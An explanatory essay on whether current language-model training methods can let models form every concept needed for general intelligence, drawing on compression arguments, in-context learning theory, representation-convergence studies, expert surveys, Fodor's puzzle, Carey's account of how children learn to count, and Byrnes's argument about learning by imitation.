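# Whether current training methods let language models acquire every concept general intelligence needs

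## The question, and how language models are trained

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build them by training a neural network to predict text, then training it further on chosen examples and on tasks that carry a reward. Researchers disagree about whether these methods can give a system every concept it would need for general intelligence. General intelligence is the ability to learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, including starting new fields. A machine with that ability is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

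Angular momentum, a measure of how much rotation a moving body carries, illustrates the disagreement. For a mass m moving at speed v around a circle of radius r, it equals m × v × r. If nothing outside twists the system, the total stays the same, which is why a skater spins faster when she pulls in her arms and a comet speeds up as it swings close to the sun. Some people have proposed deleting every mention of angular momentum from a model's training text while leaving in the ordinary material on mass, speed and rotation. This costly experiment would test whether the model could still come to use the idea. To do so, the model would have to identify the quantity that stays constant for both the skater and the comet, then apply it to a problem about something else.

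Ordinary models handle angular momentum well, but physicists had already worked out the idea and explained it in many textbooks. A system that opens a new field has no textbooks on it to learn from.

### What each stage of training changes

A language model contains a very large set of numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses its weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

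Pretraining does most of the work of setting the weights. Developers start with random values and run the network over an enormous body of text. At each position they compare its prediction with the token that really follows, and compute a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token, given all earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, over trillions of tokens. Nobody specifies which concepts the network should form, so it can learn anything that lowers the loss, from a memorized phrase to something closer to a physical law. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may answer a question, or it may add more questions, as if continuing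 an exam paper.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the base model to predict the answers. This takes far less text than pretraining and mainly changes the model's behavior, so that it replies to questions and follows instructions. Many developers add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers supply a reward.

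Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't need example answers. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. In one common form, training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. Suppose the model writes 16 attempts and four pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt counts +0.75 in the update to the model's weights and each failing one counts −0.25. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so training can reinforce a method that no person wrote down. But if all 16 attempts fail, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method needs at least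 an occasional success.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training, so conversations do not change them. The text in the model's context, including what it has written itself, does change during use, and so does the internal activity the network computes from that text. In-context learning is improvement that comes from this text and activity alone. For example, a model given three solved examples of an invented puzzle will often solve a fourth, but the improvement does not carry over to a new conversation without the examples.

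A model might work out the concept of angular momentum while reasoning through a set of problems, but it would keep the concept only as long as its notes stayed in the prompt. To make the concept last, somebody would have to store the notes or train the model on them. Research on continual learning aims to fix this by building systems that keep learning while in use and retain what they learn.

### What it takes to have a concept

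A working definition of a concept is a reusable internal representation that groups cases and supports inferences about new ones. In a neural network, an internal representation is a pattern of activity. It groups cases if roughly the same pattern arises for the skater and the comet, even though the two descriptions share few words. It is reusable if later steps of the computation can use it for different purposes. It supports inferences if the network can use it to infer something that the description of a new case leaves out.

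Correct use of the word is weaker evidence than any of this. A network can finish the sentence "angular momentum is…" with "conserved" because the two expressions often appear together in print. A better test leaves the term out and changes the setting. A child of 30 kg runs at 3 meters per second along a line that just touches the edge of a stationary playground merry-go-round, and jumps on at the rim, 2 meters from the center. How fast does it turn? The solver has to see that the child, though running in a straight line, has angular momentum about the axle of 30 × 3 × 2 = 180 units. If the merry-go-round's resistance to turning (its moment of inertia) is 240, and the child adds 30 × 2² = 120, the answer is 180 ÷ 360, or 0.5 radians per second. A solver who wrongly assumed that the energy of motion stays the same would get 0.87, so the test can distinguish the two ideas.

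The test is still imperfect for a model trained on physics textbooks, because many of them contain this exact problem. Cases provide better evidence the further they are from anything in the training data.

Models can form some groupings easily. Given two lists of objects, a model may well learn the rule "red and smaller than a microwave oven" and sort new objects by it. That rule reveals nothing about an object beyond its color and size, whereas angular momentum lets a physicist predict motions that nobody has yet observed. People disagree about how deep this difference goes. Angular momentum also combines older ideas, position and momentum, and people who regard most invention as recombination conclude that the hard part is search, because there are countless possible combinations and very few are worth naming. Others believe that human learners, including small children, do something richer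 than this kind of search, though they have found it hard to say exactly what.

### Three claims that come apart

Arguments about whether current training "is enough" tend to run together three claims:

- the coverage claim, that current training forms the concepts people already have and write about
- the formation claim, that current training yields systems able to form useful concepts absent from their data
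- the sufficiency claim, that current training methods, scaled up, are enough for general intelligence.

Someone who accepts coverage but rejects formation expects a model to know physics as it stood when its training text was collected, but not to add new ideas to it. The coverage claim is also limited to what people write about. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence assembled a panel of researchers, which produced the report AAAI (2025). According to its chapter on robots and other embodied systems, text omits the everyday knowledge that writers assume their readers share, and an agent can get that knowledge only by interacting with the world.

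Someone could also accept that training can form new concepts but doubt that this is enough for general intelligence. A model might coin a useful definition in mathematics, where a program can check the results, and still be too unreliable to run a laboratory for a year. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical failure could keep superintelligence from arriving by 2036. Beren Millidge of the model developer Zyphra described systems that become extremely good at whatever people turn into a benchmark or a training environment but never generalize properly beyond it. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalization in practice.

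If AGI must be able to open new fields, accepting sufficiency while rejecting formation looks inconsistent, because opening a field takes new concepts. Many people use a looser standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts a system as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Tasks that require forming new concepts could fall largely within the remaining 10%. Someone who thinks that powerful new concepts are rare, and that skilled use of existing ones covers most work, can therefore expect current methods to produce this kind of AGI and still reject the formation claim.

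Most of the public argument is about whether current training methods are enough to produce general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this "arguably the central disagreement" in the field and separates two questions: whether scaling will keep producing gains, and whether those gains lead to general intelligence at all.

- Scaling will do it. *Position* (2026), which disagrees, quotes a DeepMind paper of 2022 by Reed and colleagues, who held that more data, computing power and parameters (weights) could produce an agent able to take on ever more tasks with little extra data.
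- Language models are the wrong route. At Davos in January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said that they will never reach humanlike intelligence and that a completely different approach is necessary.
- Language models are a good foundation but need an addition, such as rewards for curiosity, learning that continues after release, or experience of the physical world.
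- It will make little difference to the pace of progress. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that if scaling stalled, the leading laboratories would spend a few months trying out ideas they already have, find one that works and carry on.

Job titles do not predict people's views very well. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and leads the development of its Gemini models, said at the same Davos meeting that today's systems are "nowhere near" human-level AGI, while Fortune described top executives at OpenAI and Anthropic as holding the opposite view.

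### What surveys of researchers show

The most often cited survey result comes from the AAAI study, published in March 2025. The society polled its community and got 475 respondents, of whom 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. About a fifth were students. Most respondents (76%) said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) cited the result in support of LeCun's similar claim about language models, although the question covered every current approach.

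The 76% may describe only some of the 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer on (slightly over 55% took the questions about reasoning, and 31% those about embodied AI). "Unlikely" is also vague, and a person who put the chance at one in five could reasonably have picked it. The study ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so respondents were judging the models of that time.

Newer surveys approach the matter less directly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions a standing group of experts every month. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered between mid-August and mid-September 2025; 63 of them were computer scientists, and the largest group, 97, worked at policy think tanks. The institute asked them to predict what share of the panel would regard each of several weaknesses as a serious limitation of the best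 AI systems at the end of 2030. The median predictions were:

| Weakness | Predicted share of the panel calling it serious in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Metacognition (knowing what one does not know, and guiding one's own learning) | 55% |
| Generalization | 50% |
| Embodiment | 50% |
| Hallucination | 35% |
| Reasoning | 30% |
| Collaboration between systems | 30% |
| Long-term memory | 20% |

These are guesses about other people's future opinions, and they varied widely. For embodiment, the middle half of the guesses ranged from 30% to 75%. The written explanations are more relevant to the sufficiency claim. Experts who expected few serious limitations tended to trust in more computing power, parameters and data. Those who expected many often wrote that the weaknesses are connected and that "we need entirely new architectures".

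In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median forecast is that it will happen in 2050. This is compatible with the AAAI result because the forecast doesn't specify a method, and respondents may be counting on methods that haven't been invented yet.

Two expert assessments that are not polls identify limits in current AI systems or in scaling. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, drew on interviews, a workshop and published research, and listed a "low capacity for original insights" among the limitations of AI systems as of September 2025. It left open how far progress would depend on fundamental research and how far on computing power. Constantin (2026), in the *Stanford AI100 report*, recounts that in November 2026 a panel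 of 12 experts credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years but judged that it is now short of new, high-quality data and too expensive at the frontier. They expect further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting systems reason for longer.

Given those reasons, a poll about scaling is little help in answering the question about concepts. A researcher may doubt that scaling will reach AGI because they expect data or money to run out, but still believe that models form new concepts perfectly well. Surveys can establish that experts are divided and where they expect trouble, but it takes experiments to find out whether the formation claim is true.

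Experts' forecasts have also lagged behind events. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

A forecast about mathematics bears more directly on the formation claim. In the 2025 survey, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar award. The median answer was 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Many who gave low figures argued that such problems require new concepts, which they thought current models could not supply. But even a correct proof from an AI system would not show whether the system had formed a new concept or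 combined known ones unusually well.

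## Arguments that predicting text is enough

The simplest argument that pretraining can produce every concept a system needs starts from the loss. Averaged over everything people write, the loss per token splits into two parts:

L = H(p) + KL(p || q)

Here p gives the true probability of each possible next token in people's writing, and q is the model's estimate of it. The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the writing is, and even a perfect predictor would have this much loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p || q), is the extra loss from the difference between q and p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match.

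With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss on a token is 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and 5 bits if the model gave it 1/32. Suppose that after a certain phrase people write "left" three times in four and "right" once in four. The entropy is 0.81 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 has an average loss of 1 bit, so training can still reduce its loss by 0.19 bits.

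Early in training, a network lowers its loss by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. The remaining loss is harder to reduce because it often depends on things the text doesn't state. For example, a worked physics solution might describe a skater pulling in her arms and end with her new speed. A network that has learned only what such solutions look like might spread its probability evenly over 32 plausible numbers, for a loss of 5 bits, while one that uses the conservation of angular momentum could be almost certain of the number and have almost no loss. The writer got the number by applying a law, and a network can match that on new problems only by doing something equivalent.

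However, p describes what people write, which is not always true. If half of all writers make the same mistake in a physics calculation, a perfect predictor gives that mistake a probability of one half. To do that, it would have to model both the physics and the people who get it wrong.

### Prediction as compression

A network could do just as well on problems in its training data by memorizing the answers. The reason to expect more than memorization comes from data compression.

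Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compression program. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. If the model gives the first token a probability of 0.45 and the second 0.6, the interval shrinks to a width of 0.27. One number inside the final interval identifies the whole text, because a receiver with the same model can retrace every division. A narrower interval takes more digits to specify, and the number of bits needed is almost exactly the sum of the model's losses on the text. The KL term is how much shorter the compressed file would be with a perfect predictor.

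Training a network to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested whether Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, could also compress pieces of images and recorded speech. It reduced the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, the standard formats for such data, reduced them to 58.5% and 30.3%. The weights stayed fixed, so the model could adapt only to the patterns within each 2,048-byte piece. Small networks trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the images, which suggests that the ability comes from large-scale, varied pretraining.

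These figures leave out the size of the model itself. A version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but the weights take up 14 gigabytes, and including them brought the total to 1,409%. But a full training set of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes per token, takes up about 60 terabytes, over 4,000 times the size of those weights. A network that small can't store all the text, so it can lower its loss much further by finding regularities that apply to many passages than by memorizing individual ones.

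Even rare concepts can be worth learning by this measure. Suppose a concept is useful once in every 10 million tokens and saves 5 bits each time. It lowers the average loss by only 0.0000005 bits per token, far too little to notice on a graph of training progress. Over 15 trillion tokens, though, it is useful 1.5 million times and saves 7.5 million bits. At 16 bits per weight, that is the size of about 470,000 weights, so the concept saves more bits than it takes up if the network can represent it with fewer weights than that. Gradient descent may still not find the concept, because it changes the weights in small steps and a partly learned concept may not reduce the loss at all.

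If the training text had been written by people who had never thought of angular momentum, it would contain no solutions that apply the law, which were the passages where the concept saved 5 bits. The concept would still help to predict reports about real bodies, such as a table of a comet's speeds at different distances from the sun. But such passages are uncommon, and a rough rule like "comets speed up near the sun" already provides part of the saving. If the concept helped once in 10 billion tokens and saved half a bit each time, the total would be 750 bits, a ten-thousandth of the earlier figure and enough to justify about 47 weights. These numbers are only illustrative, and the saving could be smaller. The true concept may even raise the loss where writers believe a false theory, and a concept whose first use would be in a proof that nobody has attempted saves nothing.

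So the loss is a good reason to believe the coverage claim but a much weaker reason to believe the formation claim. Supporters of the formation claim can respond with two arguments. First, training data can include material that people recorded without fully understanding it, such as genetic sequences and instrument readings, and a network might compress it using concepts that no scientist has. Second, a model might form a concept while in use, from the material in its prompt.

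### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Most documents keep to one subject and one format. A Wikipedia biography, for example, usually gives a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. To predict such a page well, a model has to infer from the first lines what sort of document it is. Xie, Liang and colleagues argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that the same inference lets a model learn from examples in a prompt. They use "latent concept" to mean the hidden property that a document's sentences share. This is a looser use of "concept", since a latent concept can be as simple as a format.

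In their account, the model's prediction is a weighted average:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum weights each latent concept's prediction by that concept's probability given the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by the start of a sentence about Marie Curie. Suppose also that the pattern "name, then nationality" starts with a probability of 1%, and that each example is 20 times as likely under that pattern as under the alternatives. One example raises the pattern's probability to 17%, two raise it to 80%, and a third would raise it to 99%. The model then predicts "Polish" without any change to its weights, so in this sense it has selected a pattern it already had.

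Xie and colleagues proved that in-context learning works for text from a mixture of simple random processes. As the number of examples in the prompt grows, the predictions approach the best possible. The proof assumes that the examples distinguish the right latent concept clearly enough from the others, and that this concept belongs to the family that generated the training text. They also trained small networks on artificial documents generated from five latent concepts. The networks learned well from prompts based on those five concepts, and did better with more and longer examples, but in-context learning failed when the prompts were based on five new concepts.

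That failure is only weak evidence about large models, because a network trained on just five patterns gains little from a general way of learning new ones. The same experiments also showed that two networks can predict text about equally well but differ in how well they learn from a prompt, which is a problem for any argument that relies on the loss alone. A 12-layer transformer, the usual design for language models, had a loss of 1.33 on new documents, and an LSTM, an older design, had a loss of 1.35. But given 64 examples in a prompt, the transformer was right 81% of the time and the LSTM 96%.

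Later work, such as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), still assumes that pretraining supplies the whole space of latent concepts and that prompts evoke them. According to *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024), how a model acquires that space is an open problem. Critics can therefore reply that the space may not contain the right hypothesis. However, the space could be much larger than a list of document types if a model can rearrange the parts of the concepts in it. Xie and colleagues suggested that a model might handle some unseen concepts by combining a familiar meaning with a familiar grammatical form, even if it had never seen the two together.

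In theory, a Bayesian predictor can consider every hypothesis that a computer could calculate. Delétang and colleagues describe the best-known example, the Solomonoff predictor. It averages the predictions of every possible prediction program, giving a program n bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Its total loss on any text is at most n bits higher than that of any n-bit program. If a theory of rotation took 1,000 bits to write as a program, the Solomonoff predictor's total loss would be at most 1,000 bits higher than that of a predictor that started with the theory, however long the text. The goal of predicting text therefore doesn't rule out learning new concepts. But no computer can run the Solomonoff predictor exactly, and the result applies to trained networks only to the extent that they approximate it.

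### Do models converge on the same concepts?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as neural networks grow, those trained on different data, including text and images, converge on one shared statistical model of the reality behind the data. If this is right, the larger a language model is, the less it matters that it learns from descriptions of the world, which might otherwise teach it only how people describe things.

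They compared models that had seen only text with models trained on images, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture they found the 10 others that the vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption the 10 that the language model represented most similarly. The score is the average share of the two lists that overlaps, from 0 to 1. Language models that predicted text better also agreed better with vision models, though the score only reached 0.16. Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence:

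- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.
- Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one.
- Deep networks tend to settle on simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly.

They described their arguments as roughly in line with the claim that scale is all you need, but added that some methods use scale much better than others.

If the hypothesis were fully true, it would support the formation claim as well as the coverage claim. A network that recovered the structure of reality from text would presumably represent some structure that no writer had noticed. But Huh and colleagues acknowledged that their mathematical argument holds only if each kind of data preserves all the information about the underlying events, and a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. They also left open whether a score of 0.16 indicates poor agreement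 or strong agreement with some noise.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the apparent convergence was a statistical artifact. Some measures give higher scores to larger networks even when the representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they randomly shuffled which caption went with which picture, calculated the scores that chance alone produces, and counted only agreement above that level. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 when agreement was measured by the overlap of nearest neighbors. This suggests that as language models improve, their representations become more like those of vision models in which items are close together, but not in how far apart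 the items are.

Even the agreement about neighbors is coarse. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbor because nothing more similar is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures and captions. For one pair of models, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more options, the vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the car's caption with one about the same make. Agreement between two vision models did not fall in this way. The paper also found that the upward trend flattened for recent language models, and that richer captions did not produce agreement on fine detail.

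Networks trained on text and networks trained on images evidently learn similar broad categories, which supports the coverage claim for the kinds of things people name. The evidence is much weaker for details that captions tend to omit, and it gives little reason to think that models trained on text recover structure that nobody has described.

### New ideas as recombinations

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (writing as TsviBT, 2023) argued that AGI is not very likely to come very soon. Some people who disagree with him doubt that forming new concepts is a separate ability. They think creative people mostly combine concepts they already have, and do it better than others because they can handle more complexity at once, start with better building blocks and search more efficiently for useful combinations. On this view, language models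 have plenty of building blocks and can combine them, but fall short in degree, for instance in noticing when a line of thought has become empty and in sticking to a plan over a long period. The current approach would then be general enough in principle, and training on more varied tasks should fix these shortfalls.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Tsvi, Abram Demski suggested that a model that knows everything people have written and can reason step by step might approach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from some combination of known facts. He added that a model that could also infer general patterns from those facts, reason from the patterns, and repeat the process would approach a larger "inductive closure". As evidence for the inductive step, he cited an experiment in which models saw only the inputs and outputs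 of an unnamed function during training and could sometimes write out its code afterward.

Combinations are easy to produce. A short program with a list of 300 mathematical properties could print about 90,000 definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and a few of them would probably be new and useful. The search problem is to find those few, and supporters of the recombination view expect further training to make this easier.

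Another difficulty is that concepts look more like recombinations in hindsight than they did at the time. Physicists worked on angular momentum in detail well before mathematicians explicitly developed the cross product. A modern textbook defines angular momentum as the cross product of position and momentum, which makes it look like two old ideas joined by a standard operation, but people at the time did not have all the pieces in that form.

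Benson-Tilsen replies by distinguishing novelty from what he calls originariness. A person has an idea originarily if it arose in that person's own thinking instead of being copied, even if others had it first. In his debate with Demski, he says children learn mostly in this way. For example, they come to think about chairs largely on their own, rather than mainly copying the concept from adults, and then attach the word. He holds that language models don't do this, and that the ability to do it is what matters for AGI.

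The point about children also undermines the comparison with unusually clever people. If almost every child builds most of an understanding of the world, then the ways a brilliant adult differs from an ordinary one, such as speed or better ideas, explain little about how human intelligence works. A model could have all the brilliant adult's advantages and still lack what both adults had as toddlers.

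It is less clear that language models only copy concepts. A network isn't given a definition of "chair"; it forms a grouping from many sentences during pretraining, which resembles what a child does. But those sentences come from people who already have the concept and mark each case with the same word, whereas a child has to group the actual chairs. How much this difference matters is hard to settle by argument, since a model could succeed with a familiar concept whether it had copied the concept or formed it.

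### Making do with existing concepts

Others accept that models may be bad at forming concepts but think this makes little practical difference. Powerful new concepts appear rarely and spread slowly. Even people may need weeks or months to fully absorb a new way of thinking. Books already explain a vast number of concepts that most people never learn to use well. A system that used all of them skillfully could perhaps do far better than people at strategy and research, including AI research. If it needed a new concept, it could try out many candidates in simulations, discard those that conflicted with observation, and retrain on the results. This would be less efficient than human insight, but it might be good enough.

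Rarity is not a good measure of importance, however, because a few concepts, such as energy or natural selection, reorganized whole sciences.

Benson-Tilsen rejects the premise that models are skilled users of the concepts they have. He argues that a person who knew everything a language model knows could do many things the model can't. Extra data could make up for slow learning, but he sees the need for so much of it as a sign that training lacks whatever lets people understand something deeply from a few cases, and that may also be what lets them form new ideas.

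Demski agreed that these were real weaknesses in the models of the time. When he discussed category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, with a language model, it explained textbook material flawlessly but made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the ideas in a slightly new way. He had not yet tried this with models trained to reason step by step, and models have become much better at mathematics since. He also doubted that the weaknesses are fundamental. Larger models generally learn more from the same data, and the BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train models on about as much language as a person learns from. Researchers in that competition roughly matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by adjusting the network's design and training on the same text more times. That is good evidence that language models can learn ordinary language from far less text than developers normally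 use, although GPT-2 was far from skilled at using scientific concepts.

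## Arguments that a trained model cannot form new concepts

Some critics argue that current training leaves models not just slow to learn but unable to form new concepts, or at least the kind that open a new field of study. The oldest such argument, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor published in 1975, is about people, but it would apply to machines as well as children if it is sound.

### Fodor's puzzle

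Suppose an experimenter shows you a pile of cards, tells you which ones are "daxes", and leaves you to work out the rule. Eventually you conclude that a dax is anything green or triangular. You had to consider that hypothesis before you could accept it, and you could consider it only because you could already think of something as green or triangular, so the cards taught you what the word means but didn't give you the concept.

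Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, sets out the argument as three premises:

- All learning consists of testing hypotheses.
- A learner can build hypotheses only from concepts it already has.
- Everyday concepts such as "dog" have no definition in terms of simpler ones.

It follows that people are born with most of their concepts in some form, even "carburetor", rather than learning them. Carey, a developmental psychologist, notes that this would cover over 500,000 concepts in the Oxford English Dictionary. She rejects the first two premises but accepts the third. *Precis of the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2011), an earlier summary of her work, gives "cause", "seven" and "gold" as examples of words whose meanings nobody can express in terms of perceptual features.

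In 1981, Fodor admitted, "I am not convinced myself" (quoted in Rule and Piantadosi, 2025, *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*). By 2008, however, he had decided that he didn't need the third premise, because even a compound concept like "green or triangular" has to appear in the hypothesis that the learner tests.

The argument applies easily to neural networks. A network's design determines everything it could compute under any setting of its weights, and training only picks one setting. Rule and Piantadosi point out that changing the weights doesn't enlarge the range of what the network could compute.

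If the argument were sound, nothing a network acquired in training would be new to it, so the formation and coverage claims would both fail. But by the same reasoning, no physicist ever formed the concept of angular momentum. Because the argument applies equally to people, it gives no reason to think that current training lacks something they have.

Rule and Piantadosi think Fodor was asking for the wrong kind of novelty. A system that can carry out any computation, as they believe human minds can, is already able in principle to express every concept a computer could represent, so learning can't add to that range. But real minds have limited memory and time, and learning can let them form concepts they couldn't form before. A mind that can combine at most five ideas at once can't directly form a concept made of six. But it can combine three of them and name the result, do the same with the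 other three, and then combine the two names. Psychologists call this chunking. Physics students do it when they learn momentum, mass times velocity, as a single idea before they learn angular momentum.

Fodor also assumed that anyone who thinks of something must already have been able to think of it. In *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023), the philosopher Michael Deigan replies that people sometimes do things by luck that they lack the ability to do. A beginner can hit the bullseye once without being able to hit bullseyes, and a learner that generates hypotheses at random can stumble on one it could not have produced reliably. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same could happen to them. The model would then have to recognize that the idea was good and retain it.

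### How children learn to count

Carey bases her answer to Fodor on research into how children learn numbers. Infants can judge quantities roughly, but not well enough to tell 10 things from 11. They can also keep track of up to three individual objects. Toddlers learn words such as "a" and "some", but none of these abilities lets a child represent exactly seven.

American middle-class children can recite the first few number words shortly after they turn two. At that point "one, two, three" means no more to them than "a, b, c". The words are placeholders whose only meaning comes from their relations to one another. Over the next year or so the children learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three" and perhaps "four", by linking each word to a remembered example of a small set. They then notice that when they count three things, the last word they say is the one they already use for three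 things. They compare the order of the words with the order of the sets and conclude that each word means one more than the word before, which gives words like "seven" an exact meaning. Carey calls this process bootstrapping, and it takes children a year and a half to two years after they learn to recite the list.

Forming a new concept may not require human language. Alex, an African grey parrot, had learned to use "one" to "six" for groups of objects. His trainers taught him names for the written numerals 7 and 8, and then that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 is bigger than 7. They never showed him which quantities the new names stood for, but he took them to mean exactly seven and exactly eight.

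The philosopher Georges Rey argues that bootstrapping does not answer Fodor. In his view, the child already had the number concepts, because she had the potential to use them, and bootstrapping only made them available for thought. Carey replies that in this sense everybody is born with every concept they will ever use, which makes Rey's claim true but trivial. Her reply seems right.

A computer model published in 2012 by Piantadosi and colleagues poses a harder problem for Carey's claim that learning to count increases what children can express. The model started with 15 basic operations, including the ability to recognize sets of one to four things, and searched more than 11,000 combinations of them for the simplest rule that fitted its examples. It learned the words up to "ten" in roughly the same stages as children, without any bootstrapping. Carey objects that nobody has shown that toddlers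 have all these operations, and that such a large search is unrealistic. But she concedes that she would drop her claim if infants turned out to have the logical resources to express arithmetic.

Carey therefore hasn't proved that the child couldn't express exact numbers at the start, which is what Fodor demanded. But she does describe a plausible way for a learner to start using a concept it couldn't use before, and the formation claim requires only that.

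*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) started from Carey's theory to test whether small models could discover zero. Language models have plenty of what Carey calls placeholders, since they learn words from their relations to other words. But a child's long-term memory changes at every stage of learning to count, with each stage building on the last, while a model's weights stay fixed when it is in use.

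### Can a model learn how to keep learning?

In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a system can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. He meant learning like that of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games by playing against itself. An update rule kept making permanent changes to its weights, and it went from random to expert play with nobody to copy. People do something comparable over a 20-year career.

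His main example is a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by adjusting its weights over a million moves. Somebody trains a transformer to predict each of those moves, much as developers train language models to predict text, then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play on. The original program would have kept getting better. Byrnes says the transformer would not, even with every earlier move in its context, for these reasons:

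1. To improve as the original would, the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of millions of weight changes, many of which build on earlier ones.
2. Its own weights can't change, so it would have to do all this in its temporary internal activity.
3. Training can only find the best imitation that a transformer with fixed weights can compute, and a complete, different learning algorithm running for millions of steps is very unlikely to be among the options.
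4. The only practical way to find out where such an algorithm leads is to run it and change real weights, which is no longer imitation.

Byrnes accepts that an ideal learner, such as the Solomonoff predictor, would find the learning algorithm and continue it, and that a transformer can imitate a few weight updates in its internal activity.

Some researchers have trained transformers on the full learning histories of other programs and reported that the transformers learned how to learn. Byrnes is skeptical because a transformer trained on a history in which another program discovers a good strategy can use that strategy right away, without having learned how to discover one. He suggests cutting off the history before the other program reaches its best performance and checking whether the transformer goes on to do better than anything in the part it was trained on. He found no such result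 in the papers he looked at.

On the other side, a reader of his essay built a small network that imitated a simple rule for learning which of several slot machines pays best. Trained on histories of 50 steps, the network was still learning successfully at step 100. This is a very easy case, and the network was an LSTM, which carries a memory forward from step to step. Another reader argued that the obstacle is the transformer's design, not imitation itself.

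Even if the narrow claim about imitation is sound, it doesn't refute any of the three claims. Developers also use reinforcement learning, and a network could form new concepts during pretraining, while its weights are still changing. The narrow claim only rules out that a base model will learn from human writing how to keep learning as the writers did.

Byrnes has broader doubts, and he admitted that he had not kept them clearly separate. He also thinks reinforcement learning can't teach a model with fixed weights to keep learning, and that models fail when a prompt contains many connected concepts absent from their training.

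### A textbook in the prompt

Byrnes illustrates the last of these doubts with an imagined model whose training text contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and nothing that depends on it. The model is then given several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that it could not solve hard problems that the books don't answer directly, or add anything to the subject. Nobody had run this experiment when he proposed it.

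His reasoning depends on how a transformer works. To choose each token, it passes the text through a fixed series of layers, perhaps 100, and each layer works on the results of the one before. This is called a forward pass. Layer 5 can use what layer 4 computed for earlier tokens, but nothing that layer 90 computed. A longer prompt lets the model do more work in parallel, but no chain of steps within a forward pass can be longer than the number of layers.

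Ideas in linear algebra build on one another in long chains. For example, an eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line. That definition is useless to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is or how it acts on a vector. Byrnes thinks a model that had never encountered any of these ideas would have to work them all out in one pass, and then do so again for the next token. A student would also find the textbook meaningless at first, but after a few weeks of study her brain has changed and the same sentences make sense. Byrnes doesn't think her notes explain the difference, because if she could send them back to herself before the course, she would still need weeks to learn the subject.

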